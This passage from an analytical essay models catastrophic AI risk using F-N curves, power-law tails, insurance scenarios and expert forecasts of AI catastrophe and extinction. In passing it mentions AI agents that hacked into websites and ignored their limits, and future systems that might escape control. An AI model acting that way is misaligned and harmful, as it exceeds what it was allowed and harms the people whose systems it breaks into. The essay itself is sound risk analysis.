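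No record could reveal this lump. In the example with α = 1.3, the shelf lies below the fitted line until about 1.4 million deaths, and on that line events at least that large occur only once in a million years. People can't record their own extinction, so every record will show zero extinctions whether p is large or small. The absence of extinctions can't help us estimate p in the way that 30 years without a large flood can help us estimate how often large floods occur.

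Small incidents could still provide evidence about p if they have the same causes as a catastrophe would. The *Hindustan Times* article, a Wall Street Journal report, mentions AI agents that hacked into websites. If agents that ignore their limits today share a weakness with future systems that might escape control, studying these cases could be as useful as studying nuclear precursors. But the evidence would come from how the agents behaved and how close they came to doing worse. An F-N curve includes only harm that occurred, so a near miss with no victims would not appear on it.

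### Models that replace the missing record

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, adds a lump of this kind to an ordinary distribution. The example is a warehouse that replaces its picking system with robots controlled by AI. Since there is no failure record for the new robots, the analyst borrows a "lookalike" distribution from older machines and mixes in a small probability ε of an extreme failure:

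P(loss above x) = (1 − ε) × P(ordinary loss above x) + ε × P(extreme loss above x)

The extreme losses follow a generalized Pareto distribution, and experts choose both ε and the tail index ξ. If ξ is 0.5, the average extreme excess is twice the scale β. If ξ is 0.9, it is ten times β, and if ξ is 1 or more, the mean loss is infinite, however small ε is. The analyst can revise both numbers as the robots work, but only slowly, because extreme failures are rare. If one job in a thousand ends in an extreme failure, there is a 37% chance of seeing none in the first thousand jobs.

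Perrier (2025) also tried to derive a heavy tail instead of assuming one. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a system that is safe until a control parameter passes a critical value, and then jumps to a harmful state. The parameter might be computing power, the system's independence or the strength of an attack on it. Let x be the amount by which the parameter exceeds the critical value. In the paper's main example, the harmful state grows as the square root of x. If the loss grows as the square of that state, the loss is proportional to x, so it has a power-law tail only if x has one.

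A different version could create a power law by itself. Suppose the loss were largest just past the critical value and shrank as x^(−k), where x is the distance past that value. A loss above N would then require x to be below N^(−1/k). If x is about equally likely to take any small value, the chance of that is proportional to N^(−1/k), so α would be 1/k. The paper's theorem mixes the two versions, because it assumes that x shrinks towards zero for larger losses, while a later formula makes x grow. Perrier calls the model a toy model, and the paper has no data to show which version, if either, fits an AI system.

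In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) start from scenarios. One team writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers combine the results. An American terrorism insurance programme already does something similar. In 2024 it asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and it specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues hope such detail will expose implausible scenarios as well as reveal neglected ones.

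Carpenter and colleagues begin with a compound Poisson process, in which events happen at random at a rate λ and each causes a random loss Z. Frequency and severity are separate, as with an F-N curve, and they emphasize that somebody has to specify the distribution of Z first. In their simplest example, Z is exponential, and a loss at least ten times the average has a probability of 1 in 22,000, while one a hundred times the average practically never happens. If Z follows a power law instead, the same process could have an infinite mean.

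The results would resemble the modelled curves for nuclear reactors and share their main weakness, which is that they can't include the probability of scenarios nobody has thought of. Sornette and colleagues could compare a reactor model with past accidents, but there are no large AI accidents to compare with, so a large error could go unnoticed.

| Model | Taken from data | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
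| Perrier, lookalike distributions | Performance of a comparable system without AI | The similarity, ε and ξ |
| Perrier, threshold crossings | Nothing | The critical value, the growth of losses and the behaviour of the parameter |
| Carpenter and colleagues | Past events, where there are any | The scenarios, their probabilities and their costs |
| Trout and colleagues | Indices of incidents and usage, and individual lawsuits | That the largest losses will keep growing |

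### Are the tails getting thicker?

The last row refers to a warning, not a fitted model. Trout and colleagues argue that losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed" if companies make little effort to control extreme risks. Their evidence is that the worst cases seem to be getting worse. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company sued Google over false statements in its AI search results. The company wants at least $110 million, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). By 2026 families were bringing a growing number of wrongful death suits.

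The largest loss can rise because there are more incidents, even if the tail gets no thicker. The largest of n events typically grows as n^(1/α), so if the tail stayed the same, four times as many incidents would make the typical maximum about seven times as large at α = 0.7 and three times as large at α = 1.3. The increase from a refund to $110 million is far larger, but Trout and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, and nothing suggests that the refund was the most expensive AI failure of 2022. The $110 million was also demanded in a lawsuit and is not a recorded loss.

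If the tail did have α below 1, selling more policies would make an insurer less safe. An insurer with ten times as many policies collects about ten times as much in premiums, but at α = 0.7 its total claims would typically be 27 times as large. Policy limits protect the insurer from this by leaving the largest losses to others. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cover some disasters below about $50 billion but almost none above it.

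The people who wrote the report have a commercial interest in the subject. They come from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has backing from the Lloyd's insurance market, and from QBE, Generali, Aon, Anthropic, OpenAI and academia. Those other than Trout do not necessarily endorse all of it. PYMNTS reports that some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance. Insurers have an incentive to publish alarming results, but they also need customers and investors to believe that they can price the risk. Still, the large estimates of AI companies' liabilities in the Hindustan Times article, tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, come from insurers that specialize in AI.

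### Slopes from expert forecasts

Forecasters can give probabilities for events that no record contains. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Experts in the relevant fields and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated the chance by 2100 of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, and the chance of extinction. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes combined. Participants were also asked about AI separately.

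Extinction would kill ten times as many people as the smallest event that counts as a catastrophe. The implied α is therefore the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the probability of catastrophe to the probability of extinction.

| Forecasters and cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, all causes | 20% | 6% | 0.52 |
| Superforecasters, all causes | 9% | 1% | 0.95 |
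| Experts, AI | 12% | 3% | 0.60 |
| Superforecasters, AI | 2.1% | 0.38% | 0.74 |

(Converting the probabilities into frequencies first changes α by at most 0.04.)

All four values are below 1 and fall within the range found for wars, earthquakes and epidemics. They don't show that experts expect AI disasters to follow a similar power law, because a line can be drawn through any two points. The second point, extinction, is also at the upper limit, where any lump of probability would be. The AI experts' medians make extinction a quarter as likely as a catastrophe of any size above 10%. That ratio may reflect a belief about what a hostile AI system would do to the survivors and have nothing to do with smaller accidents.

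We can test this by extending the lines towards smaller events. If the AI experts' line continued down to 1,000 deaths, and the risk were spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, there would be about six AI disasters of at least that size every year. The superforecasters' line gives between six and seven. None has happened so far. The simplest reading is that forecasters see AI catastrophe as separate from the accidents that happen now. They may also expect most of the risk to come later, when AI is more capable, which would explain part of the difference.

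Using medians causes a further problem because the resulting slope may not match any forecaster's. Suppose three forecasters give catastrophe and extinction probabilities of 5% and 4%, 20% and 2%, and 40% and 5%. Their slopes are 0.10, 1.00 and 0.90, but the median probabilities, 20% and 4%, give a slope of 0.70.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newest project, reported in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), gives only one point on the F-N curve, the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. Its expert panel put that chance at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Four leading AI models, which now produce regular forecasts for a public dashboard, had medians of 0.47%, 6% and 12.3% for the same years. The dashboard also covers smaller harms, but it counts economic damage and illness as well as deaths, and treats $220 billion of damage as equivalent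 to 100,000 deaths. Those forecasts could be combined with the others only by accepting that equivalence.

Joining points from different surveys is worse. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports that a panel of 272 experts convened by MIT researchers gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by 2030. If we plot that at a million deaths and the other panel's 0.3% at 800 million, α is 0.64, an ordinary value for a disaster record. But IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that the MIT panel's definition of catastrophe also includes $100 billion in losses or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024 cost the United States tens of billions of dollars, so a loss of $100 billion is much closer to past experience than a million deaths.

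Some surveys cover outcomes that can't be plotted on the horizontal axis of an F-N curve. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked published AI researchers about the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median had been 5% a year earlier. A permanent loss of power might kill nobody or nearly everybody, so these answers can't be converted into a frequency of N or more deaths.

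It is also hard to tell which forecasters to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' probability of extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters', and the two groups' track records give no reason to prefer either estimate. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the groups had done about equally well on the 38 shorter-term questions resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between a participant's short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

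### Risk limits stated as probability times severity

Some proposals for regulating or approving AI systems multiply the probability of harm by its severity. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, writes the expected loss from one use of a system as

P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average severity of the harm

The formula holds only if the average exists, which Srivastava lists as an assumption. If α is below 1, the average exists only when an upper limit is set, and two assessors who chose different limits could reach opposite decisions from the same test results. It helps that Srivastava separates expected losses from extreme ones, requires assessors to disclose heavy tails and does not combine everything into one score. The method is a single author's proposal, and Srivastava says nobody has yet tested whether it improves decisions.

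A lump of probability at extinction causes more trouble than a flat slope in the F-N curve. Suppose a regulator allows AI at most 1,000 expected deaths a year. To show that AI meets this limit, someone would have to establish that the yearly probability of extinction is below 1 in 8 million. Spread evenly to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% probability of extinction comes to about 390,000 expected deaths a year, and the experts' 3% comes to about 3.1 million. These are about 390 and 3,100 times the limit, so the disagreement between the two groups, which months of debate failed to resolve, would not affect the decision. Reducing deaths from ordinary accidents would not affect it either, even if that saved 900 lives a year.

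A regulator could instead set a separate maximum probability for each severity, such as 1,000 deaths, a million deaths and extinction. The assumed maximum death toll would then not affect the results for smaller disasters, and a good record on small accidents could not offset a high risk of extinction. Engineers already do this when they draw a limit line on an F-N graph. Evidence might eventually show whether AI meets the limit for 1,000 deaths. The limit for extinction would still depend on judgement, but people could see that judgement, which an average would hide.

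*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay republished in 2026, rejects even that use. It argues that a probability carries no authority unless somebody can explain how they arrived at it, and that forecasts of extinction from AI do not come from any validated method. If two people predicted an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, we would ask for their evidence rather than start preparing. It also argues that governments have to justify burdensome restrictions to the public, and that in a liberal democracy they should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Its authors do not object to forecasting in general, and one of them advises the institute's expert panel.

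The objection is strongest against multiplying a guessed probability of extinction by 8 billion deaths. A guess of one in a million and a guess of one in a thousand can then both outweigh everything anyone has measured, and the calculation doesn't show whether either guess was made carefully. But a government that leaves extinction out is in effect setting its probability to zero, which no record supports either. In the example with 100 fatal accidents a year and α = 1.3, using zero would understate expected deaths by more than half if the true probability of extinction were above 1 in 18 million a year.
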